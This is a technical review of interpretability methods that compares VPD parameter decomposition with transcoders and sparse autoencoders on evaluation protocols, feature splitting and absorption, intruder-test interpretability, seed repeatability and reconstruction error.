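An appendix to the VPD paper removes the difference in objective by training transcoders on the model's predictions too. Once a transcoder replaces the first MLP layer, its errors enter the residual stream, and researchers have to decide whether later transcoders should receive them as input. This choice doesn't arise when each transcoder trains on its own layer.

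Under the clean-input protocol, the original model runs on the text first. Each transcoder then receives the vector that its MLP layer received in that run, and the transcoder's output replaces the MLP layer's. Errors in earlier transcoders therefore don't affect the inputs to later ones.

Under the error-propagating protocol, each transcoder writes its approximation into the stream that later transcoders read, so errors can build up through to the last layer.

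The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP layer and keeps the other three. Researchers do this for each layer in turn and average the results.

Transcoders can score differently under the three protocols only because they copy their layers imperfectly and pass the errors on. When they train together on the model's predictions, the later ones can adapt to the errors of the earlier ones.

Suppose the first MLP layer should raise the value along some direction in the residual stream to 10. The second layer outputs the amount by which this value exceeds 9, so the correct output is 1. The first transcoder raises the value only to 9. If the second transcoder is trained on this faulty input, it can lower its threshold to 8 and output the correct $9 - 8 = 1$. On a clean input it then gives $10 - 8 = 2$, twice the right amount. A second transcoder trained on clean inputs can keep the threshold at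 9, but it outputs 0 on the faulty input.

Bussmann trained PLTs and CLTs under the clean-input and error-propagating protocols, and PLTs under the single-layer protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 latents active. The table gives the CE degradation for the PLTs and for VPD.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with error propagation |
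| PLTs trained with error propagation | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | (trained with masks) | 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders run on clean inputs, as in training. The PLTs used 32 latents per layer to score 0.18, but even with 16 they scored 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. With error propagation, the best PLTs scored 0.32, at the bottom of VPD's range, so the two methods were close. The appendix counts active parts per module, which favours VPD over PLTs more than either of the other counts. Counting parameters would improve the PLTs' position further.

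Under the wrong protocol, the loss of the same PLTs rose by 2.9 to 3.5, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by 18 to 33. The CLTs showed the same pattern. VPD's loss was higher than the best transcoders' in matched conditions, but it stayed roughly the same across conditions.

### Faithfulness or more varied training

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying the MLP layers. They give two reasons for VPD's stability. The first is that its training covers many patterns of partial removal, including some that resemble each protocol. The second, in their view more fundamental, is that its subcomponents come from the model's own weights and work with its neurons, so a masked run carries out part of the original computation. They see VPD's higher loss in matched conditions as a consequence of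 being faithful to the original model.

The evidence for compensation is good, because a PLT that scores 0.32 with faulty inputs and at least 1.6 with accurate ones can't be a close copy of its layer. The failure in the other direction is harder to interpret. In the example above, the transcoder with a threshold of 9 copies its layer perfectly and still gives the wrong output because its input is wrong.

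The PLTs trained one layer at a time had no errors from other transcoders to adapt to, and they didn't collapse. Replacing a single layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. Four such rises would total 0.52 to 0.76, and replacing all four layers raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, so adding up the single-layer errors accounts for most of the rise. Standard PLTs are also trained one layer at a time, so the collapse mainly concerns transcoders trained together on the model's predictions, which isn't how researchers usually train them. VPD still did better than the separately trained PLTs when all four layers were replaced, but worse when only one was.

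Varied training could explain VPD's stability even if faithfulness contributes nothing. VPD's random masks cover a changing selection of matrices, so the matrices before a masked one are sometimes intact, which resembles a clean input, and sometimes masked too, which resembles error propagation. By contrast, each transcoder was trained under only one protocol.

Training transcoders under a random mixture of the three protocols and testing them under each could separate the two explanations. If the loss stayed near 0.3 under all three, VPD's stability would be weak evidence of faithfulness, since an ordinary transcoder could be trained to have it. If the transcoders couldn't do well under all three at once, the link to the original weights would look more important. In the appendix, each transcoder was trained under only one protocol, and none had the penalty on later layers that Braun, Taylor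 and colleagues had used to keep activations close to the originals.

VPD also becomes less robust as conditions differ more from those in training, as one would expect if its robustness came from varied training. VPD trains against three adversarial updates per training step, and the decomposition is somewhat robust to 20 updates but not to 320. After 320 updates, the KL divergence is 40, more than half of the roughly 67 that Bushnaq and colleagues report when they set all the model's weight matrices to zero. They consider the decomposition less robust than they would like.

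VPD's selection method may also have helped. During training, the importance network takes activations from the original model as input, so errors in the masked run don't affect which subcomponents are selected. Under error propagation, a transcoder's latents are selected using the altered stream. If the tests kept VPD's usual arrangement, its selection used clean inputs even under the error-propagating protocol.

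Some of VPD's scores are also hard to reconcile. Masking one MLP layer should normally do less damage than masking all four, but VPD's loss rose by at least 0.32 either way. In the paper's main evaluation, masking all 24 matrices, including those in the attention layers, raised the loss by only 0.23. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The collapse of the mismatched transcoders is far too large for this discrepancy to matter, but it makes it impossible to tell which method did better under error propagation, where the results were close.

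### Training budgets and a single model

VPD's developers ran the comparison themselves. Bussmann was well placed to train strong transcoders, having helped develop BatchTopK. However, the developers tuned VPD's settings throughout the project while using the same learning rate for all the transcoders.

The amount of training differed more. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on about 13.1 billion tokens, 26 times as many as each transcoder. The gap in compute was even larger, because each VPD step runs the model several times to find damaging masks and also updates the importance network.

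The transcoders might have improved with more data. Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion tokens of the Pile to train transcoders for a model with 160 million parameters. But when Braun, Taylor and colleagues increased the training data for their standard SAEs from about 400 million to 800 million tokens, they saw no noticeable gain in accuracy at a given sparsity. That makes a large improvement less likely, though SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 are weak evidence about transcoders that replace four layers at once.

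VPD had a harder task in one respect, because it decomposed the attention matrices as well as the MLP matrices, and its MLP subcomponents had to work while parts of the attention layers were missing. The transcoders only had to replace the MLP layers.

All these results come from one four-layer model, which gives errors few layers in which to build up. VPD may not have the same advantage on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports weak results for VPD on single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, though mainly on how interpretable and distinct the subcomponents are. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect VPD to need a larger importance network for larger models and more adversarial steps for deeper ones, which would require more compute.

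## Splitting and absorption measured as dictionaries grow

Counts of active parts are hard to interpret if the parts change with the size of the dictionary, as SAE latents do. In an early example, Bricken and colleagues saw one base64 latent become three. Shi and colleagues mention another example from Cunningham and colleagues, who found several versions of an apostrophe latent, each for a different context, and took them to be finer units.

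But an SAE can also split a feature when the data contains no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with exactly two features, where each point lies near one of two centres in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents got a better combined score for accuracy and sparsity than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. The extra latents probably help by approximating the random scatter around each centre, which two latents can't reproduce. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found at least ten latents that together encoded one binary distinction about position in a sentence. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

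Larger dictionaries also find new features. Leask and colleagues (2025) identified latents in a large SAE that were unlike any in a smaller one. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by about 10%. The additional latents in a larger dictionary can therefore represent new features, new divisions of old features, or both.

### Live subcomponents at four capacities

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits in the same way by decomposing their 67-million-parameter model with half, one, two and four times the main run's 38,912 subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens.

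| Method | Smallest capacity | Largest capacity | Live parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs and CLTs | about 4,000 | about 32,000 | grow roughly in proportion |
| VPD | 19,456 | 155,648 | 6,500 to 7,000 throughout |

VPD's sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same across the four runs. By contrast, if a transcoder with a fixed average number of active latents has eight times as many live latents, each fires an eighth as often on average. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same flat pattern, without giving figures, for every other model they have decomposed, including several toy models and a small language model trained on simple stories.

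This is good evidence that spare capacity doesn't cause splitting in VPD. But even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so capacity was never scarce. VPD may already have divided the weights in that run as finely as its objective rewards, and the limited kinds of splitting that its definitions allow could be equally present in all four runs.

The flat count could also arise if surplus subcomponents died early in training and never recovered, a familiar problem in SAEs. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of the latents in large SAEs stopped firing in one set of experiments, and an extra training term for dead latents reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. The number of live parts therefore depends partly on how training treats dead ones. VPD does pass a small gradient to subcomponents with zero importance, which should help them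 recover. A stronger test would be to deliberately split some subcomponents, start training from that decomposition, and check whether VPD merges them again.

The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is also hard to reconcile with the 9,972 live subcomponents in the main run, because the paper's list of training runs gives the main run as the normal-capacity run in this test. The two definitions of "alive" don't explain the difference. The main count includes subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million. Importance can't exceed 1, so each of these subcomponents must have nonzero importance more than once per million tokens, and the capacity test's definition should give a count of at least 9,972.

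One possible explanation is that the capacity test counted only MLP subcomponents, to match the transcoders. The MLP matrices have 68% of VPD's capacity, and 68% of 9,972 is about 6,800. However, their share of live subcomponents may differ, and in the second layer it is only 54%. Or the test may have ignored very small importances. Bushnaq and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless activations, which makes it difficult to choose a cutoff. They don't say which explanation is right. The count would still be flat under either if the same rule applied to all four runs.

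### Matching parts between small and large runs

Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether the transcoders' additional latents were new features or pieces of old ones. They compared the directions that parts write to in a small run and a large one, and counted two parts as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. A part from the small run with several matches in the large one has probably split.

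When the PLT grew eightfold, from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, 57.0% of the latents in the smaller PLT had more than one match in the larger one. Across the same eightfold increase in capacity, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

The 57.0% is convincing evidence of splitting in transcoders, but the 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting in VPD, because a subcomponent with no match can't have two. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average similarity between a write vector and its best match in another run was only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for PLTs trained in the usual way, so many VPD subcomponents may have had no match above 0.5. The share with at least one match would show how much this matters, but the paper reports only the share with more than one.

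The results were qualitatively similar for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which makes them more convincing. Many more VPD subcomponents should have had a match at 0.3, so a low share of double matches at that threshold would be stronger evidence than the 2.7%.

Reversing both the read vector and the write vector of a subcomponent leaves its rank-one matrix unchanged, so the same subcomponent can have opposite write vectors in two runs. The paper's description of the test doesn't mention any correction for this. Without one, the test would find both matches for only about a quarter of the subcomponents that had split in two. Even then, the true share of split subcomponents would be at most about 11%, far below the PLTs' 57%.

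The test also covered only one of the two matrices in each MLP layer. For VPD, it used the write vectors of $W_{\text{out}}$. A layer computing in superposition may use this matrix largely as a single map. Splits by type of input seem more likely in $W_{\text{in}}$, whose read vectors can distinguish between inputs.

These problems don't affect the count of live subcomponents, which requires no matching between runs, so the flat count is the stronger of the two results.

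### Splitting caused by the sparsity penalty

The main counter-evidence from the method's own history is SPD's spurious splitting under a strong importance penalty. This splitting largely disappeared once masks could no longer fall below zero. In their post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues note that it differs from ordinary feature splitting because they had increased the penalty, not the dictionary size.

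The function that turned SPD's importance outputs into masks had a slope of 0.01 below zero, so an output of $-5$ gave an importance of $-0.05$. When the random part of the mask was zero, the model ran with that subcomponent multiplied by $-0.05$. The slope was meant to keep a gradient flowing to inactive subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that if a subcomponent didn't affect the model's output, scaling it slightly below zero shouldn't matter.

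Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. VPD therefore sets every negative importance to zero when it runs the model, and uses the slope only when it computes gradients.

The fix answers most of the objection. In an SAE, both dictionary size and the required sparsity affect how narrow the latents are. VPD seems to have removed the dependence on size, but its penalties still affect how finely it divides the weights. Researchers could repeat the capacity test but vary the penalties instead, to see whether the number of live subcomponents stays the same over some range of settings.

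### The first-letter test for absorption

A count of live parts can't detect absorption, because a general latent that has stopped firing on some of its cases is still alive. To find the missing cases, researchers need to know where the latent should fire. Chanin and colleagues used spelling because the correct answer is always known, and "starts with S" is a general feature that covers many specific words. A language model receives a word such as "short" as a single token, without its letters, but it often learns the first letter.

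Researchers first train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a word's first letter from the model's activations. The probe gives a direction for each letter and shows how much information about that letter is available. Researchers then look for the latents that best identify the same letter. They start with the best single latent and add others if each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, as *Tree SAE* (2026) describes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the right words with few false alarms. The added latents count as splits, so a letter with separate latents for its capital and lowercase forms isn't mistaken for a case of absorption.

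The last step is to find words where the probe detects the letter but none of these main latents fires. If another latent supplies the missing information, it has absorbed the feature.

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs varied widely in how well their latents identified first letters, and none matched the probe. Shi and colleagues report that the latent that failed to fire on "short" had an F1 score of 0.81 for words starting with S, so it would have looked like a reliable detector. Deleting the latent for "short" lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the odds about 400-fold. Deleting any other latent changed this relative score by less than 0.5. Removing only the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent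 eliminated the effect, so that direction was responsible.

Across the collection, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35, and it rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues point out that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand, with no estimate of false positives. The test counted a case only if one absorbing latent had a dominant effect, so it would have missed a feature that several latents absorbed together. Because the test relied on deleting latents and observing the effect on spelling, it stopped working from layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B onwards, where the information about the letter has moved to another token.

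*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, removes the last limitation by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of deleting latents. In the version that *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses, full absorption requires all the main latents to be essentially zero while a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation along the probe's direction. That latent's direction must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's. The similarity condition excludes very little in a small model, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude. A separate score measures partial absorption, in which the main latents fire too weakly and others make up some of the difference.

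### Dictionaries designed to absorb less

SAEBench compared seven SAE designs on the same training data. Shi and colleagues report that increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for all seven but worsened absorption for six. A small dictionary isn't a good solution, because an SAE with fewer latents than there are features tends to merge features that often occur together, which is known as hedging.

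The exception was the Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann et al., 2025). It arranges its latents in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation vector using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest group includes the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". On the token "short", that group can supply the S direction only if the "starts with S" latent fires. In an ordinary SAE, the "short" latent could supply it instead.

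On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE reduced first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explaining two percentage points less of the variance in the activations. The improvement is large and the loss small, but this result covers only one kind of feature. In models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant features, the Matryoshka SAE did no better than other designs. Its nesting also imposes a hierarchy that the model itself may not use.

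Newer work still uses the first-letter test. *Tree SAE*, which is designed to learn hierarchies of features, uses it to measure splitting and absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends it from letters to families of related concepts in GPT-2. This matters because a method could do well on spelling and badly on everything else.

Small differences between designs may not mean much, though. Shi and colleagues ran SAEBench evaluations five times on the same SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Some scores varied by less than 0.3% of their average, whereas the least reliable varied by 23%. They didn't test the absorption score, so how much it varies between runs is unknown. A fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too large to be noise, but a difference of a few hundredths could be noise.

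### Running the test on subcomponents

The SPD and VPD papers report no absorption test. This is a serious gap, because the definitions of parameter decomposition don't rule out absorption and the penalties can reward it. Someone could run the first-letter test on VPD's existing decomposition, with changes to several steps.

The first change concerns where to measure a subcomponent's contribution. An SAE latent writes to the same space that the probe reads, but a subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the residual stream and writes to the neurons. Researchers would therefore train the probe on the matrix's output. If $q$ is the probe's direction for a letter and $x$ is the vector entering the matrix, then

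$$q \cdot Wx = \sum_c (V_c \cdot x)(U_c \cdot q) + q \cdot \Delta x .$$

Each term except the last is one subcomponent's contribution to the letter, and the last is the Delta-component's contribution. The terms add up exactly, which is an advantage over SAEs, whose reconstruction error can hide part of the letter's direction.

Deciding whether a subcomponent has "fired" is harder. $V_c \cdot x$ is almost never exactly zero, so the tiny threshold used for SAE latents wouldn't work. Causal importance can be exactly zero, but that could mean either that the subcomponent has stopped responding to the word, as in absorption, or that it responds normally but the first letter doesn't affect the model's next prediction.

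Using both measures would separate the two cases. Suppose a subcomponent usually detects words starting with S, and the test word is "short".

| $V_c \cdot x$ on "short" | Causal importance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| about as large as on other S words | high | the subcomponent works normally |
| about as large as on other S words | zero | the prediction doesn't depend on the letter |
| close to zero | zero | absorption, if a subcomponent for "short" supplies the letter |

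The test also needs prompts on which the letter matters, such as spelling questions or alphabetical lists. A model with 67 million parameters may not be able to answer these, in which case failing to find a first-letter subcomponent would not be evidence about VPD. The gender of names might be a better choice, since Bushnaq and colleagues have already studied how this model predicts possessive pronouns such as "his" and "her". "Female name" would be the general feature and individual names the specific ones. If a subcomponent for female names failed to respond to one common name, while another subcomponent responded to that name and supplied the gender, VPD would have absorbed the feature.

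Running this test on all four decompositions from the capacity test, and on transcoders for the same MLP layers, would show whether absorption grows with capacity as it does in most SAEs. VPD's flat count suggests that it wouldn't, though some absorption could be present at every size. Absorption seems more likely to vary with the importance penalty, since it reduces the penalty by using fewer subcomponents per token.

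## Interpretability scores and repeatability across training runs

VPD settles on about the same number of subcomponents at every capacity, but those subcomponents could still be hard to interpret or differ between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues checked for both problems in their 67-million-parameter model. They had a language model judge whether the texts that activate each subcomponent have something in common, and they repeated the training from different random seeds to see whether the same subcomponents came back.

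### Finding the intruder

Researchers usually score a latent by having a language model describe it and then testing how well the description predicts where the latent fires. A good latent may therefore get a low score because its description is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, leave out the description. Their judge sees five short passages and has to pick the intruder. Four of the passages activate the latent, while the intruder activates only other latents. The task is easier when the four have something in common. Random guessing gives a score of 20%.

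Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, on 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model, and averaged 65%. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. They mostly scored higher than Claude, so Claude probably wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

Bushnaq and colleagues counted a VPD subcomponent as active wherever its causal importance reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard PLTs and CLTs, and better than transcoders trained on the model's predictions. VPD scored far lower when they included smaller importances.

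Transcoders' interpretability scores are harder to match than those of SAEs. When Paulo and colleagues used descriptions to predict which passages would activate a latent in a 160-million-parameter model, transcoders scored 79% and SAEs 70%. However, VPD's good result comes from one small model, and *Weights Read and Write Features* reports worse scores on matrices from Gemma and Qwen.

### Ignoring small importances

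Bushnaq and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that switching off every subcomponent with an importance below 0.1 raises the model's loss by only 0.01. Another reason for the threshold is that, during training, the masks can already shrink a subcomponent with an importance of 0.05 almost to nothing.

The comparison filtered out only VPD's weak activations, though transcoders have them too. Paulo and Belrose found that a latent's weakest activations were the hardest to judge, with accuracy up to 20% lower than for its strongest. Filtering them out would probably raise the transcoders' scores as well. A fairer comparison would raise each method's threshold until the loss had risen by the same 0.01.

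VPD's score also depends on its importance network. If a subcomponent responds strongly to a passage but has an importance of zero there, the judge never sees that passage among the four activating examples. Bushnaq and colleagues report that strong responses and high importances both tend to follow recognisable categories, but they ran the intruder test only on the importances.

### What a coherent set of examples leaves out

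Because the test scores each part separately, it doesn't penalise redundancy. If a transcoder replaces one latent for digits with ten latents, one for each digit, all ten should get nearly perfect scores. The average may well rise, although researchers now have ten parts to study instead of one. If splitting raised the transcoders' scores, equal scores would understate how well VPD did. The test is also unlikely to detect absorption, because the activating examples can't include the words a latent misses. A latent for words starting with S looks coherent even if it never fires on "short".

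The judge also sees only the texts that activate a part, not what the part writes or how it changes the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues point out that people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. VPD partly avoids this problem, since a subcomponent should have high importance only where removing it would change the predictions. But the examples don't show whether the subcomponent makes a particular next word more or less likely.

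High scores can also appear when there is little to find. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that they could still get high scores from an automated judge that used descriptions. When they repeated the SAE training, about half the latents for the trained GPT-2 reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, but this share was much smaller for the random one.

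### Comparing two training runs

Bushnaq and colleagues measured repeatability with mean max cosine similarity. For each vector from one run, they found its highest cosine similarity to any vector from another run, then averaged these values.

Suppose run A finds the vectors $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and run B finds $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. The best match for $a_1$ is $b_1$, with a similarity of 1, and the best match for $a_2$ is $b_2$, with a similarity of 0.6, so the average is 0.8. Matching run B's vectors to run A's instead gives an average of 0.9, because $b_1$ and $b_2$ both match $a_1$ best, with similarities of 1 and 0.8, and the poor match for $a_2$ is not included.

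In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) prefer to pair the latents one to one for this reason, but they found that doing so made little difference in practice.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method from five seeds. The transcoders had about 4,000 latents, of which 16 were active. The researchers included VPD's untrained vectors for comparison.

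| Method | Mean max cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| PLTs, standard training | 0.81 |
| CLTs, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| PLTs trained on predictions | 0.44 |
| CLTs trained on predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD vectors before training | 0.13 |

VPD is far more repeatable than chance but far less repeatable than standard PLTs. The training objective seems to explain much of this gap. The repeatability of PLTs drops from 0.81 to 0.44 when they train on the model's predictions, probably because many different layer outputs lead to similar predictions. VPD also trains on predictions, and it is slightly more repeatable than transcoders with that objective.

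However, the objective may not explain everything. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a version of VPD to match the model's internal activations. Its error on them was 0.33, compared with 0.41 for ordinary VPD, so ordinary VPD matches the activations almost as well without being trained to. Training the new version from several seeds would show whether matching activations makes VPD more repeatable.

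The averages also don't show how the similarities are distributed. VPD's 0.48 could mean that most write vectors have a mediocre match, or that 40% match perfectly and the rest are no better than chance, since $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.13 \approx 0.48$. The second case would be much more encouraging, especially if the repeatable subcomponents accounted for most of the model's computation.

### Why whole subcomponents score lower

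For whole subcomponents, the figure is only 0.28. It isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of two cosines:

$$\cos(UV^\top,\, U'V'^\top) = \cos(U, U')\,\cos(V, V').$$

The similarity between two subcomponents' matrices is the product of their read-vector and write-vector similarities, so if both are 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25. Multiplying VPD's two averages gives $0.48 \times 0.52 \approx 0.25$, close to the measured 0.28. Untrained subcomponents score about 0.01 on the same measure. If a PLT's encoders and decoders both had a similarity of 0.81, the product would be about 0.65.

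Reversed signs can make the same subcomponent look like a bad match in the table, but they don't affect the matrix comparison, which gives a similarity of 0.28. That corresponds to about 0.53 for each vector, so reversed signs can't explain most of the gap between VPD and standard PLTs.

### Seeds and canonical units in SAEs

The 0.81 for PLTs does not show that activation methods are repeatable in general. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different seeds and counted a latent as shared by two SAEs if its encoder and decoder both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of a 160-million-parameter model, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The overlap was lower when dictionaries were larger and when more latents were active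 at once, so the small, very sparse PLTs in the VPD paper had favourable conditions.

Some unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer to find out what the unrepeatable latents do. These latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four for every repeatable latent to make up for how rarely they fire. Their directions changed from run to run but stayed within much the same lower-dimensional region.

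The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and SAEs recovered them in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in a single two-dimensional plane, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs trained with different seeds divided the plane differently.

More training data makes SAE latents more repeatable, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations fairly accurately, but only 2% of its latents closely matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8%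 of the latents still almost never reappeared in other runs.

Even a repeatable latent might not be a basic unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members can't be divided further. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

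VPD's subcomponents don't meet this standard either. They differ between seeds, so they aren't unique. Each is a rank-one matrix, which can't be split into matrices of lower rank but can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that share a write vector.

### Wrong parts or many right answers

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random fraction of it will converge on the same features if both have the same objective, there is enough data, training reaches the best possible loss, and every solution with that loss contains the same features. The same reasoning applies to VPD. Its runs shared an objective and used plenty of data, so the most likely explanations for their differences are that training falls short of the best possible loss or that solutions with different components can reach it.

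An adversary can still ruin VPD's predictions, which is evidence that training falls short. SPD's consistent results on the model with five features in two dimensions show that parameter decomposition can be repeatable when a clear answer exists and training finds it.

A matrix can also have many equally good decompositions. For example, the matrix that multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5 is a sum of two rank-one matrices along any pair of perpendicular directions. If the inputs point equally in all directions, nothing in VPD favors one pair over another. Two runs whose pairs differ by 45 degrees would have a similarity of 0.71 for each vector and 0.5 for each matrix, although both describe the same operation exactly.

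In the comments on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the LessWrong post announcing VPD, the developers write that VPD would have trouble telling circuits apart if a layer had many that the model used on every token, because no way of dividing them would reduce the number in use.

If different runs merely cut the same larger components into different pieces, grouping the pieces should make the runs much more similar. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this, and the similarity rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because they hadn't tuned the grouping method carefully.

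Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as many different settings of its weights work equally well. They argue that having many such settings is part of why neural networks learn well. The show notes for *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with their co-author Lee Sharkey, go further and state that no decomposition is objectively right, because every method cuts a continuous object into discrete parts.

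The argument from learning is suggestive but incomplete, because it concerns different networks that do the same job, whereas every VPD run decomposes the same weights. The argument applies to VPD only to the extent that VPD can move weights between subcomponents without affecting the predictions it tests.

Bushnaq and colleagues also consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than repeatability, with good reason. Singular value decomposition gives essentially the same answer every time, but it can't find the five mechanisms in the toy model. Among the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, the most repeatable design explained less of the variance in the activations (83%) than a TopK SAE of similar sparsity (89%).

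Two different decompositions that are both faithful should still imply compatible predictions about the model. Researchers could delete a subcomponent found in one run from the weights and record the tokens on which the model's output changes. They could then express the deleted matrix in terms of the other run's subcomponents and check whether those subcomponents are important on the same tokens.

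## What each decomposition leaves unexplained

Both approaches need an extra term, beyond their sparse parts, to reproduce a model exactly. This term appears as error nodes in transcoder graphs and is called the Delta-component in VPD. It makes the total exact however good or bad the sparse parts are, so an exact total is not evidence for either method.

### Dictionary error and dark matter

An SAE's reconstruction error at one token is

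$$\varepsilon(x) = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x).$$

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured this remainder in SAEs of increasing width and found that a power law plus a constant fitted the error best. The constant implies that some error would remain at any width, so features that the SAE had no room for can't account for all of it. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain dense structure, such as random noise, which a sparse sum can't capture.

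In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well linear functions of the original activation could predict an SAE's reconstruction error. They ran published SAEs on about 247,000 activations from language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

In most layers, a linear function of the activation accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the SAE's error. Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions, whose strengths are always 2 and 3 when present. The squared error is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, so each missing feature adds a fixed amount. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

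The direction of the error was harder to predict. The best linear map from activation to error explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. Shrinkage could explain part of this, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short, but not all of it. A map that only corrected their length would produce output pointing the same way as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the map's output and the activation was only about 0.5.

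Engels and colleagues call the part of the SAE's error that the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. When they compared wider SAEs with the same number of active latents, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers. They concluded that the features an SAE has yet to learn are mostly in the linear error, and that the nonlinear error may be something no SAE of this kind can learn.

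As a check, new SAEs were trained separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59%, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the conclusion about very large SAEs depends on a trend continuing beyond the widths tested.

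The researchers also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping an SAE's decoder directions and searching for a better set of active latents for each activation. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAEs on the components feeding into the layer did a little better, but predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

### Does the model use what the SAE misses?

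Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, found that the error affects later layers. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as expected, but many others did far more.

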